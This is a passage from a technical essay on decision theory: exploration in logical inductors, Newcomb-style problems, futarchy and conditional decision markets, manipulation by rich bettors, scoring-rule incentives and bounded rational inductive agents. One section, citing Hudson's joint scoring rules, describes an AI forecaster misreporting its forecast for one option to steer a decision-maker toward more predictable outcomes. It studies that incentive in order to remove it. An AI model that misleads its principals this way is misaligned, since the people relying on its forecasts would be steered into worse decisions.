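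For an agent with no mentor, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits. It then gives a cautious algorithm whose average shortfall goes to zero when its inputs come from a fixed distribution. Even without traps, exploring every action wastes effort on options that there is no reason to recommend. Oesterheld and colleagues instead have the agent test hypotheses that predict higher rewards.

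### Explored actions and chosen actions

With exploration, the agent can also take the same action for two different reasons. It can take the 10 because the 10 looks best, or because it thought it was too unlikely to take the 10. The results may differ between these cases, and the market learns from whichever case occurs.

*Musings on Exploration* discusses a version of the troll's bridge in which staying brings 0.5 and crossing safely brings 1, but if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent starts with a low estimate for crossing. It crosses only when exploring, the bridge explodes every time, and the estimate goes to 0. Contracts on crossing settle infinitely often and the traders price them correctly, yet the agent never finds out that crossing by choice would be safe. The essay calls this an unfair test because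 the troll deliberately punishes experiments, which are how an agent learns about causes.

Garrabrant's own example needs no troll. Change the utility in the five-and-ten problem to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets much more if the market expects it to take the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, while one that reliably takes the 10 gets (10 + 0)/1000 = 0.010.

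If the agent now explores with probability ε = 1%, the market can predict its usual choice but not the days on which it explores, so the price of "the agent takes the 5" stays near 99% or 1% every day.

| The agent's usual action | Utility on days it takes the 5 | Utility on days it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104 | (10 + 99)/1000 = 0.109 |
| 10 | (5 + 1)/1000 = 0.006 | (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011 |

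In both rows, taking the 10 yields 0.005 more utility than taking the 5. If the agent usually takes the 5, it learns from exploring that the 10 is better, and it switches. The market then comes to expect the 10, and utility on a normal day falls from 0.104 to 0.011. Going back to the 5 for a day would yield only 0.006, so the agent converges to taking the 10 almost always.

Without exploration, the pessimist could have helped this agent by holding the conditional expectation for the 10 near 0. The agent would then have kept taking the 5, the market would have stayed certain that it would, and the agent would have received a utility of 0.105 every day.

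The example is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should take both prizes. Those who would take both can say that the agent is right to take the 10, since the day's prediction is already fixed and the 10 adds 0.005 to it. On this reading, the market's conditional expectations are accurate, but they only cover what the 5 would bring to an agent that everyone expects to take the 10. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get nearly ten times as much.

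The result depends on what information the predictor has. Here the prediction is the agent's own market price, which cannot reflect in advance whether the agent will explore. If the predictor had access to each day's action in advance, taking the 5 would bring 0.105 even on an exploration day and taking the 10 would bring 0.010, so the agent would learn to take the 5.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar computing power that tries to imitate it. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. At first both cooperate. When the agent explores, it defects against an opponent that expected cooperation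 and gets 1. It learns that defecting pays and does so more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, so both get 0.2. If the agent now explores by cooperating, it gets 0. Exploring on a given day doesn't affect the opponent's prediction for that day, so the agent never learns that its habit of defecting makes the opponent defect.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a general result of this kind for algorithms that learn the value of each action by trial. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. Standard algorithms that explore forever come to estimate the value of every action accurately. If a learner does this and increasingly takes the action that looks best, any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable.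 In their version of Newcomb's problem, reliably taking one box brings 10 and reliably taking both brings 5. But when the environment's response to a policy is held fixed, taking both always brings 5 more than taking one, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. The learner can settle on one-boxing, the better outcome, because nothing corrects its beliefs about untaken actions, though it is not guaranteed to do so.

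In an example from Bell and colleagues, a self-driving car chooses each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial favours careful driving. But once these cars are common and known to be careful, other drivers may cut them off, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly.

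The threshold rule can also rule out a good outcome. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one behind. Then the agent always leaves the small box when it sees a full large box. If the agent saw a full large box infinitely often, the market would become almost certain that it leaves the small one, and the price of taking both would fall below ε. The rule would then make the agent take both, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is perfect. So the agent sees a full large box only finitely often, and after that the large box is always empty.

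An obvious remedy is for the agent to explore on days others can foresee, so that it learns what happens when its actions are predictable. *Predictable Exploration* identifies two difficulties. First, if the agent's own market can foresee the exploration, the prices of the other actions that day go to zero, and conditional expectations for them become unreliable again. Second, in games, an agent that predictably cooperates gives its opponent a reason to defect, so the agent would learn to defect anyway.

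The essay partly addresses the second difficulty by having the agent explore over policies, such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect my opponent to". For the first, it suggests choosing the policy with a version of the market that has run for less time. That early market can't predict the exploration, so its conditional expectations stay meaningful, but other agents that compute for longer can predict it and respond. The chosen policy then uses information from the later market. The early market has to be early enough for others to predict the choice, yet developed enough for the choice to be sensible, and the essay doesn't define "sensible".

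## Conditional prediction markets used to make decisions

Companies and governments could base their decisions on the same kind of conditional bets. The economist Robin Hanson described "decision markets" in a 1999 article and later called their use in government "futarchy", as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Under futarchy, voters and their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and bettors predict how each proposed policy would affect it. The government adopts the policy with the highest predicted welfare.

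Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, imagines a smaller version in which Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. People bet on what the share price will be in six months in two markets, one conditional on Musk being fired and the other on him staying. Once the board decides, it refunds all bets in the market for the option it rejected. If the board just chooses the option with the higher price, it chooses the same way as the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

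### A rich bettor and a good policy

Suppose welfare is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and a contract on a policy pays one cent per point of welfare if the government adopts that policy. The current policy brings 50 points, and contracts on it cost 50 cents. A new policy would bring 80 points, but a rich bettor profits from the current one and wants to keep it.

Better-informed bettors spend $1 million on contracts on the new policy. The rich bettor sells them as many as they want at 45 cents each, staking the other 55 cents of the dollar each contract might pay. That comes to about 2.2 million contracts and a stake of about $1.2 million. Because 45 cents is less than 50, the government keeps the current policy and refunds everyone. If the government had adopted the new policy, the rich bettor would have lost 35 cents per contract, or about $780,000. With the refund, it can block the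 policy again next year.

A commenter on Dynomight's post suspected that better-informed bettors therefore cannot win a rich manipulator's money over time the way they would in an ordinary prediction market.

Unlike the traders in a logical inductor, human bettors can bring in money from outside. If the informed bettors staked more than the rich bettor, the price would rise above 50 cents, the government would adopt the policy and they would collect their winnings. But each of them gains only if enough others join in, and their money could be earning interest elsewhere. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the prediction site Manifold's newsletter, points out that this lost interest is a general weakness of conditional markets. A contract that costs 45 cents and is worth 80 cents returns 78% if the government adopts the policy. If the chance of adoption is only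 1%, the expected return is 0.78%, far below the 4% a savings account might pay. The rich bettor also forgoes interest, but its profits from the current policy may make up for it.

Manipulation can also get a bad proposal approved. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers markets that approve a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of a digital token. It describes ways for a proposer to raise the token's price in the "pass" market without creating an equal amount of value, and concludes that a robust version still needs human reviewers.

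### Why honest forecasts require some random choices

Even a forecaster with no stake in the decision can gain by misleading the decision-maker. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes the correct figure for A is 70%.

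In this kind of market, each expert in turn can replace the current forecast and is paid according to how much the new forecast improves on the old. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is $10,000 times its squared error, where finishing on time counts as 1 and finishing late as 0. An expert who raises A's forecast from 60% to 70% receives $700 if A finishes on time and pays $1,300 if A finishes late. If the true chance is 70%, the expert gains $100 on average.

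But if the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved B's forecast. If the expert instead lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager hires A and the expert expects to earn $100, while the false forecast for B is never scored because B is not hired.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every expert in the market an incentive to report honestly. With only one expert, a scoring rule can reward an honest report of which option is best.

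Chen and colleagues extend the negative result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about such an option, their payments depend only on the other options, about which they agree. Any given report therefore has the same expected payment for both experts, so honest reporting cannot be uniquely best for each of them.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker can give forecasters an incentive to be honest by dividing each payment by the probability of choosing the option taken. Suppose a manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The manager then multiplies payments for forecasts about the less favoured developer by 20, and payments for forecasts about the favourite by about 1.05.

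If the expert reports honestly, the manager has a 5% chance of hiring A and pays an average of $100 × 20 = $2,000 when that happens, so the expected gain is still $100. If the expert lies about B, the manager is more likely to hire A, but the multiplier is smaller and the expected gain on A is again $100. The lie also loses the expert an expected $10,000 × 0.15² = $225, because the manager still hires B 5% of the time and multiplies the loss by 20 in those cases.

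| Expert's forecast for B | Expected payment if the manager always hires the favourite | Expected payment with random choices and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | $0 | $100 |
| 65% (false) | $100 | −$125 |

Both the random choice and the scaling are needed to deter the rich bettor. If the government adopted the new policy at random 1% of the time but still used ordinary refunds, blocking the policy would cost the rich bettor an average of only about $7,800 per attempt. Multiplying payments by 100 as well would raise the average cost to $780,000. A bettor with more than that at stake might still pay it. The result of Chen and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that experts care only about their payments from the market. It also treats each forecast separately, so an expert who bets several times might still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

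Scaling makes individual payments very large. If the manager hires A after giving A a 5% chance of being hired, the honest expert receives $14,000 if A finishes on time and pays $26,000 if A is late, for an average gain of $100. The manager can also lose more. If the forecast for A started at 60%, the most the manager could owe for A without scaling is $3,600, which happens when experts correctly become certain that A will be late. With scaling, this maximum rises to $72,000 if A had a 5% chance of being hired and $360,000 if A had a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit if the chance of taking some option can get arbitrarily close to zero.

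The decision-maker must also be willing to act on the random draw. A manager could perhaps accept hiring the worse developer one time in twenty, but no government should start a war because a random draw selected an option that had a 1% chance.

### Securities in place of scores

An expert who might have to pay $26,000 may not have the money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) solves this by having traders pay in advance for securities. If an option has probability φ of being chosen, a security on one of its outcomes pays 1/φ dollars if the decision-maker takes the option and the outcome occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the purchase price is not refunded.

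Suppose the manager has a 5% chance of hiring A and otherwise hires B. A security on A finishing on time then pays $20 if the manager hires A and A is on time. A trader who thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time values the security at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20 = 70 cents. If it costs 60 cents, the trader expects to gain 10 cents, as in an ordinary prediction market. But 95% of the time the manager hires B and the trader loses the 60 cents.

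Wang and Pfeiffer prove that these securities give the same expected payments as the scoring version, although the actual payments can differ. A trader can't lose more than the purchase price, and doesn't need to know φ when buying as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

For a logical inductor, the $20 security is the same as twenty shares in "the manager hires A, and A finishes on time". Its price equals the conditional price because the number of shares is one divided by the chance of hiring A. In the five-and-ten problem, the chance of taking the 10 goes to zero, so the number of shares in such a security would grow without limit.

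### When the choice itself is evidence

The rich bettor can hold a policy's price down because nobody ever tries the policy. When people do try an option, bets on it settle, and its price can be an accurate conditional expectation. The price can still mislead a decision-maker, because the choice of an option is itself evidence about the world. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* shows how this could happen when a board that knows more than the bettors decides whether to keep a chief executive.

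In a simplified version of Hanson's example, a company's shares will be worth $70 if the board fires the chief executive. If the board keeps the chief executive, they will be worth either $10 or $80. The two values are equally likely, and only the board knows which is correct. The average is $45, so firing is better given what the bettors know. But the board will keep the chief executive only if the shares would then be worth $80, so contracts on that option cost $80. Anyone comparing the prices would conclude that keeping the chief executive is better. Hanson's own example is a deliberate worst case, and he thinks the problem is rare overall.

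Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, tested an example of Dynomight's in a real market. It involves two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that this is heads.

A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. After the market closes, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and each contract on that coin pays a dollar if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded.

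Before traders learned whether coin B was the heads coin or the tails coin, coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, yet the price of B rose to 90 cents. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, and the organiser would flip A and refund anyone who had bet on B. If B was the heads coin, they would win. In Hanson's model of this market, the wrong coin sometimes ends up with the higher price. If that happens 10% of the time, a contract on B is worth about 93 cents. Another user set up derivative markets on the two coins to correct the price, but the gap remained.

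This design still leads to good decisions if the closing prices reflect what everyone has learned. The organiser then flips B when it is the heads coin and A otherwise, which gives an 83.6% chance of heads. The early price of B is misleading only if someone reads it as the chance that B lands heads.

Dynomight then devised a version in which the price is still wrong at the moment of decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that B's type is revealed, so the market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. If B costs more than A before the reveal, bets on B go ahead if the market closes first or if B is revealed to be the heads coin. The probability that they go ahead is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that they go ahead and win is 0.59. A contract on B is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If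 the market closes first, the organiser flips B, the slightly worse coin.

Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the reduction can be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would put its price at 62 cents. The organiser would then flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

So8res, a commenter on Dynomight's original post, objected that a bettor can rely on other people's information only if those people determine the result. Suppose you accidentally bid a coin up from 40 cents to 51 just before closing, when a price above 50 means the coin will be flipped. The high price isn't evidence that somebody has found out the coin is good, because you caused it, so you should sell. Nobody should bid an option into first place without believing it is best. This seems right if nothing more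 can be learned before the decision. In the version with the random closing time, though, the reveal may still prevent a loss for a buyer who pushes B into first place.

Hanson agrees that both coin markets give biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after bettors set prices but before anyone decides. He proposes holding the market just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he proposes a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. The price of waiting then reflects the value of learning more, which no longer inflates the price of coin B.

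Critics have argued that the bias can arise even when the market makes the decision, because its choice may reveal what other bettors know about the economy. Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that building a monument lowers it by 2. If 80% of approvals happen in good times and 80% of rejections in bad times, expected welfare is 88 given approval and 60 given rejection. The market would favour the monument even though building it lowers welfare. Hanson answers that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that is not in the prices. This bias would disappear if final prices included what bettors knew about the economy, but bettors with private information may not reveal all of it before the market closes.

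The Manifold newsletter called the coin market artificial because policies rarely have exactly known odds or a scheduled reveal. It also reported a contest in which Manifold users played rock, paper, scissors against the user Tumbles, who chose each move before the betting opened. The users played the move with the highest price and won 4–3. Random play would win such a contest half the time, and the newsletter doubted that this was a meaningful test.

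### Rejecting some winning proposals at random

A random decision reveals nothing about what the decision-maker knows. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both came up 1, tossing a coin to decide whether to change policy. Bets conditional on that roll would give unbiased estimates. But the government would adopt a policy at random one time in 72, which could be harmful.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests the less demanding method of randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. This should give good estimates of what happens if a proposal is rejected, though Hanson acknowledges that estimates of what happens if it passes could still be biased.

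A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the random draw. Bettors would need a separate contract for random rejections, because most rejections would still be ordinary ones. If 50 out of 100 proposals would normally pass, the rule would reject an average of 2.5 of these in addition to the usual 50. Fewer than 5% of all rejections would then be random, so ordinary rejections would settle most bets on "the proposal is rejected".

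Random rejection also doesn't stop the rich bettor from blocking a proposal by keeping its price low. The proposal never qualifies to pass, so the random draw never applies to it, and bets on adopting it are refunded as before. To make those bets settle, the government would sometimes have to adopt proposals whose prices are too low to qualify.

### Whether a different payout rule could help

Dynomight also argues that no payout rule can make people bid their true beliefs if bets are always refunded when the final price is below some threshold. The argument covers any rule that otherwise bases the payout on what the bettor paid, the final price and the outcome.

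Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a coin's final price will reach the threshold, and that if it does, the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. You might put the chance of heads if the price stays below the threshold at 20%, which makes 40% overall, or at 40%, which makes 50% overall. These two beliefs differ only in cases where you get a refund, so any contract is worth the same to you under both, and no one can tell from your bid which one you hold.

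The first version of the proof required the two beliefs to agree only on the average outcome when the bet goes ahead. A reader pointed out that a payout could also depend on other features of the outcome's distribution. Dynomight then required the beliefs to agree on the whole joint distribution of price and outcome when the bet goes ahead, which fixes the proof.

Another commenter argued that a decision market does not need every price to reveal a true belief, as long as the best option gets the highest price. When one option's bets are refunded, bets on the other option go ahead. The theorem's proof considers one market at a time, so it does not show that the wrong option will win. Dynomight relies on the coin examples to argue that it will.

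The theorem is consistent with the scaling method, which avoids guaranteed refunds by giving every option some chance of being chosen at every price. Dynomight accepts that randomisation and other methods can give causal estimates, though with drawbacks, and thinks conditional markets are still worth using as one source of evidence among several.

### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a decision-maker who wants to take the best option every time, never choosing at random. An AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy would have an incentive to steer this decision-maker towards options with predictable results.

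Suppose option X succeeds 60% of the time and option Y only 5% of the time. If the penalty is the squared error, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 when X is chosen and about 0.05 when Y is chosen, because Y almost always fails. The forecaster therefore wants Y to be chosen, and canforecast Y honestly while claiming that X succeeds 1% of the time. The decision-maker then chooses Y, and the false claim about X is never scored.

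Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. If two forecasters make the same forecasts, both get a net score of zero whichever option the decision-maker takes, so neither gains from steering the choice to Y. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* asked whether forecasters might try to make the world less predictable to hurt their rivals. The reply was that this would hurt all the forecasters equally, so the effect would also cancel out.

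Suppose both forecasters make the false claim about X, and the decision-maker takes whichever option has the highest forecast from either of them. If one forecaster truthfully raises its forecast for X to 60%, the decision-maker takes X. The truthful forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24 and its rival's is about 0.59, so it gains about 0.35 by telling the truth. A single dissenting forecast is enough to get X tried, whereas in a betting market a dissenter with $1 can hardly move a price that someone else is defending with $99.

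The motives cancel out only if the forecasters know roughly the same things. A forecaster that knows more than its rival about developer A still gains when the manager hires A.

Participants in an online discussion considered whether this kind of competition could fix the logical inductor that takes the 5. One idea was to split every trader into two copies with the same knowledge and make their combined earnings zero, so that neither copy could profit by steering the agent towards outcomes that are easier to predict. But the designer would have to keep the copies from learning to cooperate or plan ahead, and a trader that cared about the outcome for other reasons would still have a motive to manipulate the agent's choice.

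The change would also leave the price of the 10 undetermined. It would depend on the market's beliefs from earlier, when the agent's action was less certain. The participant who raised this expected those leftover beliefs to be fairly reasonable, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require them to be. The pessimist also doesn't need a motive. It is a fixed program that bets against the 10 whether or not it gains by it, and two copies would make the same bets.

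## Requiring the agent to test advice that promises more

Decision markets and logical inductors both keep a price for every option, including those nobody takes, and a pessimistic trader can hold down the prices of untaken options without losing money. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory that doesn't use these prices. It judges an agent by what it chooses, how much reward it expects from that choice, and how it treats advice that promises more. The agent may reject such advice only if it keeps testing the advice and the results keep falling short of the promise.

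### Promises, tests and records

Each day the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the other options. When it chooses, the agent also estimates the day's reward as a number between 0 and 1.

A hypothesis is a source of advice that recommends an option every day and promises a reward for taking it. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld compares the agent to a chess novice in a room with ten people who suggest moves. One of them might say that moving a knight gives a 60% chance of winning. A hypothesis can specialise by promising 0 on days when it has nothing useful to offer. The designer picks the class of hypotheses the agent must consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

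The theory needs three more terms:

- The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate.
- A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of days on which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended.
- The *record* of a hypothesis is the sum of (reward − promise) over the days in its test set so far.

A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two requirements. The first is *no overestimation*. For any positive number, the average of the agent's estimate minus its reward over all days so far must eventually stay below that number. The second is *coverage*. For each hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it on only finitely many days, or there is a test set on which the record, evaluated on the days of rejection, goes to minus infinity.

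Suppose the agent can take the 5, for a reward of 0.5, or another option, for a reward of 0.1. A hypothesis recommends the other option and promises 0.9. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.8. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis but has to keep testing it, because any finite number of tests lowers the record by only a finite amount. Ten tests, for example, bring it only to −8. The tests can become as rare as the agent likes, provided they never stop.

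### The five-and-ten problem line by line

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the 5 every day and correctly estimates 0.5. The class includes the hypothesis "take the 10, expect 1".

1. The hypothesis promises 1 and the agent estimates 0.5, so the agent rejects it every day.
2. To cover the hypothesis, the agent therefore needs a test set on which the record goes to minus infinity.
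3. Whenever the agent takes the 10, it gets 1, so a test adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the record. The record is 0 after any number of tests, and also if there are no tests at all.
4. So the agent cannot reject this hypothesis infinitely often and still be a BRIA. From some day onwards, a BRIA's estimate must be 1.
5. If the agent takes the 5 on a fraction f of days, its average reward is 1 − f/2. With an estimate of 1, it overestimates by about f/2 on average, so f must go to zero.

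A BRIA therefore takes the 10 with limiting frequency 1. The third step differs from logical induction, where void contracts never count against the market. If the agent never tests a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a record of 0 and the agent fails the coverage requirement.

Neither requirement is enough on its own. An agent that always takes the 5 can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0.5, or cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, since it then never rejects any.

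The argument doesn't use a proof about the 10 or a conditional probability. It also doesn't depend on any estimate the agent would give for the 5 after switching to the 10, because a BRIA gives an estimate only for the option it takes.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by describing an auction that produces one. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero. Every day the auction goes through the same steps:

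1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent gets.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether or not it won.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, but the average amount paid per day to all hypotheses together must go to zero. For example, the auction can pay 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis i on day n.

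The second condition limits overestimation. Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards and leaves as winning bids, and no account goes below zero. The winning bids, which are the agent's estimates, can therefore exceed its rewards by at most the total allowance. In the example, the total allowance is about 12.3 over the first 1,000 days, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.0123 a day on average. Over a million days, this limit falls to about 0.00002 a day.

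The first condition guarantees coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate and still loses the auction, it had too little money to bid its full promise. Its account holds its allowances so far plus its record on the days it won. The allowances grow without limit, yet the account holds less than 1 at every such loss. If there are infinitely many such losses, the record must therefore go to minus infinity. If a hypothesis stopped winning, its allowances would accumulate until it could bid its full promise, and it would then win the next time it promised more than any other bidder could bid.

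A hypothesis may have to save for a very long time before it can win a bid. Suppose "take the 10, expect 1" needs just over 0.5 to outbid a hypothesis that recommends the 5. It has enough after about 50 days if it is third on the list, about 150,000 days if it is fifth, and about 3 × 10²¹ days if it is tenth. It then needs to win only once, because it pays about 0.5, receives 1 and can bid the full 1 from the next day.

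If a designer pays larger allowances, good hypotheses get their first test sooner, but bad hypotheses also get more money, and the agent spends more days following them. On AXRP, Oesterheld describes this trade-off as the main influence on how fast such an agent learns.

### What it costs to block an option

If the pessimist from the logical inductor enters this auction with $99 and its rival enters with $1, the rival still wins. The pessimist recommends taking the 5 and promises 0.5, while the rival recommends taking the 10 and promises 1. The rival pays a dollar and gets a dollar back, so it can win every day despite having less money.

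In the auction, a hypothesis cannot bet against the 10. It can keep the agent from taking the 10 only by winning with a different recommendation, and the agent then follows that recommendation and observes the reward. To win against a bid of $1, the pessimist must promise $1 for the 5 and win the tie. It then pays $1 and receives 50 cents, so after about 200 days it can no longer bid $1. In the logical inductor, the pessimist lost no money by keeping the agent from taking the 10.

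An agent gives up more to test advice than a logical inductor does, though. A market can give an untested trader a tiny sum and track whether its bets make it richer, with little effect on prices. An agent has to either follow a recommendation or not. In Oesterheld's example, someone who is told to exercise more and ignores the advice never finds out whether it was good. Testing also exposes the agent to traps, since some hypothesis in the class recommends the trap and promises a reward of 1.

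### Guarantees on average reward

The argument about the 10 works for any option with a dependable reward. Suppose that on each day t a fast program can pick out an option and a number Lₜ such that the agent gets at least Lₜ whenever it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ never falls short, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. This also protects the agent from the bookmakers of the Dutch book argument, at least in the long run, because an agent that can always get a certain amount by declining their bets will average at least that amount.

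A similar theorem covers options whose rewards nobody can predict. Suppose the reward for one option is a remote binary digit of π, a different digit each day, and the reward for another is a known amount. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, the first option's average reward is 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test, so the agent must eventually accept its promises. The same holds for any other promise below 0.5. The agent therefore learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above. Unlike Eisenstat's repair for the market, this agent does not require a proof about each action.

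The promises are essential to these results. A simpler learner might try several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward. Suppose the agent gets whatever number it picks from a list. One policy always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on days when the list is 0.2 and 0.4, and the second on days when it is 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The worse policy looks better because it was tested on lists with larger numbers. In the auction, the first policy promises 0.4 when the list is 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.9 when it is 0.6 and 0.9. It keeps both promises and outbids the second.

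The auction adds very little to the computing time the hypotheses need. If each hypothesis needs time proportional to g(t) on day t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where the designer can make q grow as slowly as they like. The agent only has to run the hypotheses introduced so far and find the highest bid, whereas the algorithm for logical induction has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders.

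Some extra computation is unavoidable. If an agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option, yet it would reject the hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1. It would therefore not be a BRIA unless it estimated 1 on all but finitely many of the days on which it has a choice.

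### The case against requiring random choices

Random tests would also have removed the bias in comparing the two policies, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. Random choices can solve the problem for the agent that uses a logical inductor too. Oesterheld and colleagues accept both points but think that a theory of rationality should not require an agent to randomise.

Their main target is the regret standard common in research on bandit problems. An agent's regret is the extra reward that the best hypothesis in its class would have earned, holding fixed what each option was worth on each day. The agent meets the standard if its average regret goes to zero.

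Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a gamble pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it chooses the gamble. An agent that always plays safe could apparently have earned 1 every day by gambling. An agent that always gambles earns 0 when it could have earned 0.5 by playing safe. No fixed pattern of choices brings average regret below 0.25, so the agent can do better only by tossing a coin its environment cannot predict. A BRIA learns to take the safe option, because a hypothesis that promises 0.5 for it is always right, and every test of the gamble pays 0.

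Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents nearly always have access to such coins in practice. To predict such a coin, an opponent would need the agent's source code, the exact state of its machine and everything its cameras recorded. They still think it odd to base a theory of rational choice on the rarity of such opponents. This objection is fairly weak on its own, since most theories of learning assume something about the environment.

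They also give an example in which minimising regret lowers the reward the agent receives. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. A predictor makes the first option worth 1/4 + p/2 and the second worth p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, and its regret is p²/4. Regret is therefore lowest at p = 0, where the expected reward is only 1/4, while the expected reward is highest at p = 1, where it is 3/4.

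| Probability of taking the first option | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent with no regret earns a third as much as the agent with the most regret. This is another version of Newcomb's problem, so a philosopher who would take both boxes can reply that the second option is better on any given day.

That reply does not apply to a variant where both options are always worth 1/4 + p/2, because nobody has a reason to prefer the second option there. The regret standard still cannot distinguish an agent that earns 0.75 by always taking the first option from one that earns 0.25 by always taking the second, since every agent has zero regret.

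A BRIA learns to take the first option in both versions if the predictor foresees each day's choice, including those the agent makes as tests. The auction can run without randomness, so a predictor with slightly more computing power can foresee these choices. If the predictor foresaw only the agent's usual choice, the tests would favour the second option, as they did for the agent that explored at random.

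Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom choices could be used to build a BRIA. Such an agent would choose well for a reason that is not part of the logical induction criterion.

### Investing in policies

Participants in an online discussion of futarchy suggested a market that relies on random choices. Investors put money behind policies rather than predictions about them, and the decision-maker picks each policy with a probability equal to its share of the money. If the chosen policy falls short of the best possible outcome, its backers lose money to the backers of the other policies. The design is based on EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an opponent may set the rewards. EXP3 divides each loss by the probability of the choice that caused it, for the same reason that a decision market with random choices scales up its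 payments.

Suppose the pessimist puts $99 behind the 5 and a rival puts $1 behind the 10. On the first day, the agent takes the 5 with 99% probability. The 5 falls 0.5 short of the best possible reward, so some of the pessimist's money goes to the rival. If each transfer lowers the odds in favour of the 5 by 5%, the agent is equally likely to take either option after taking the 5 about 90 times. The rival loses nothing when the agent takes the 10, because the 10 brings the best possible reward.

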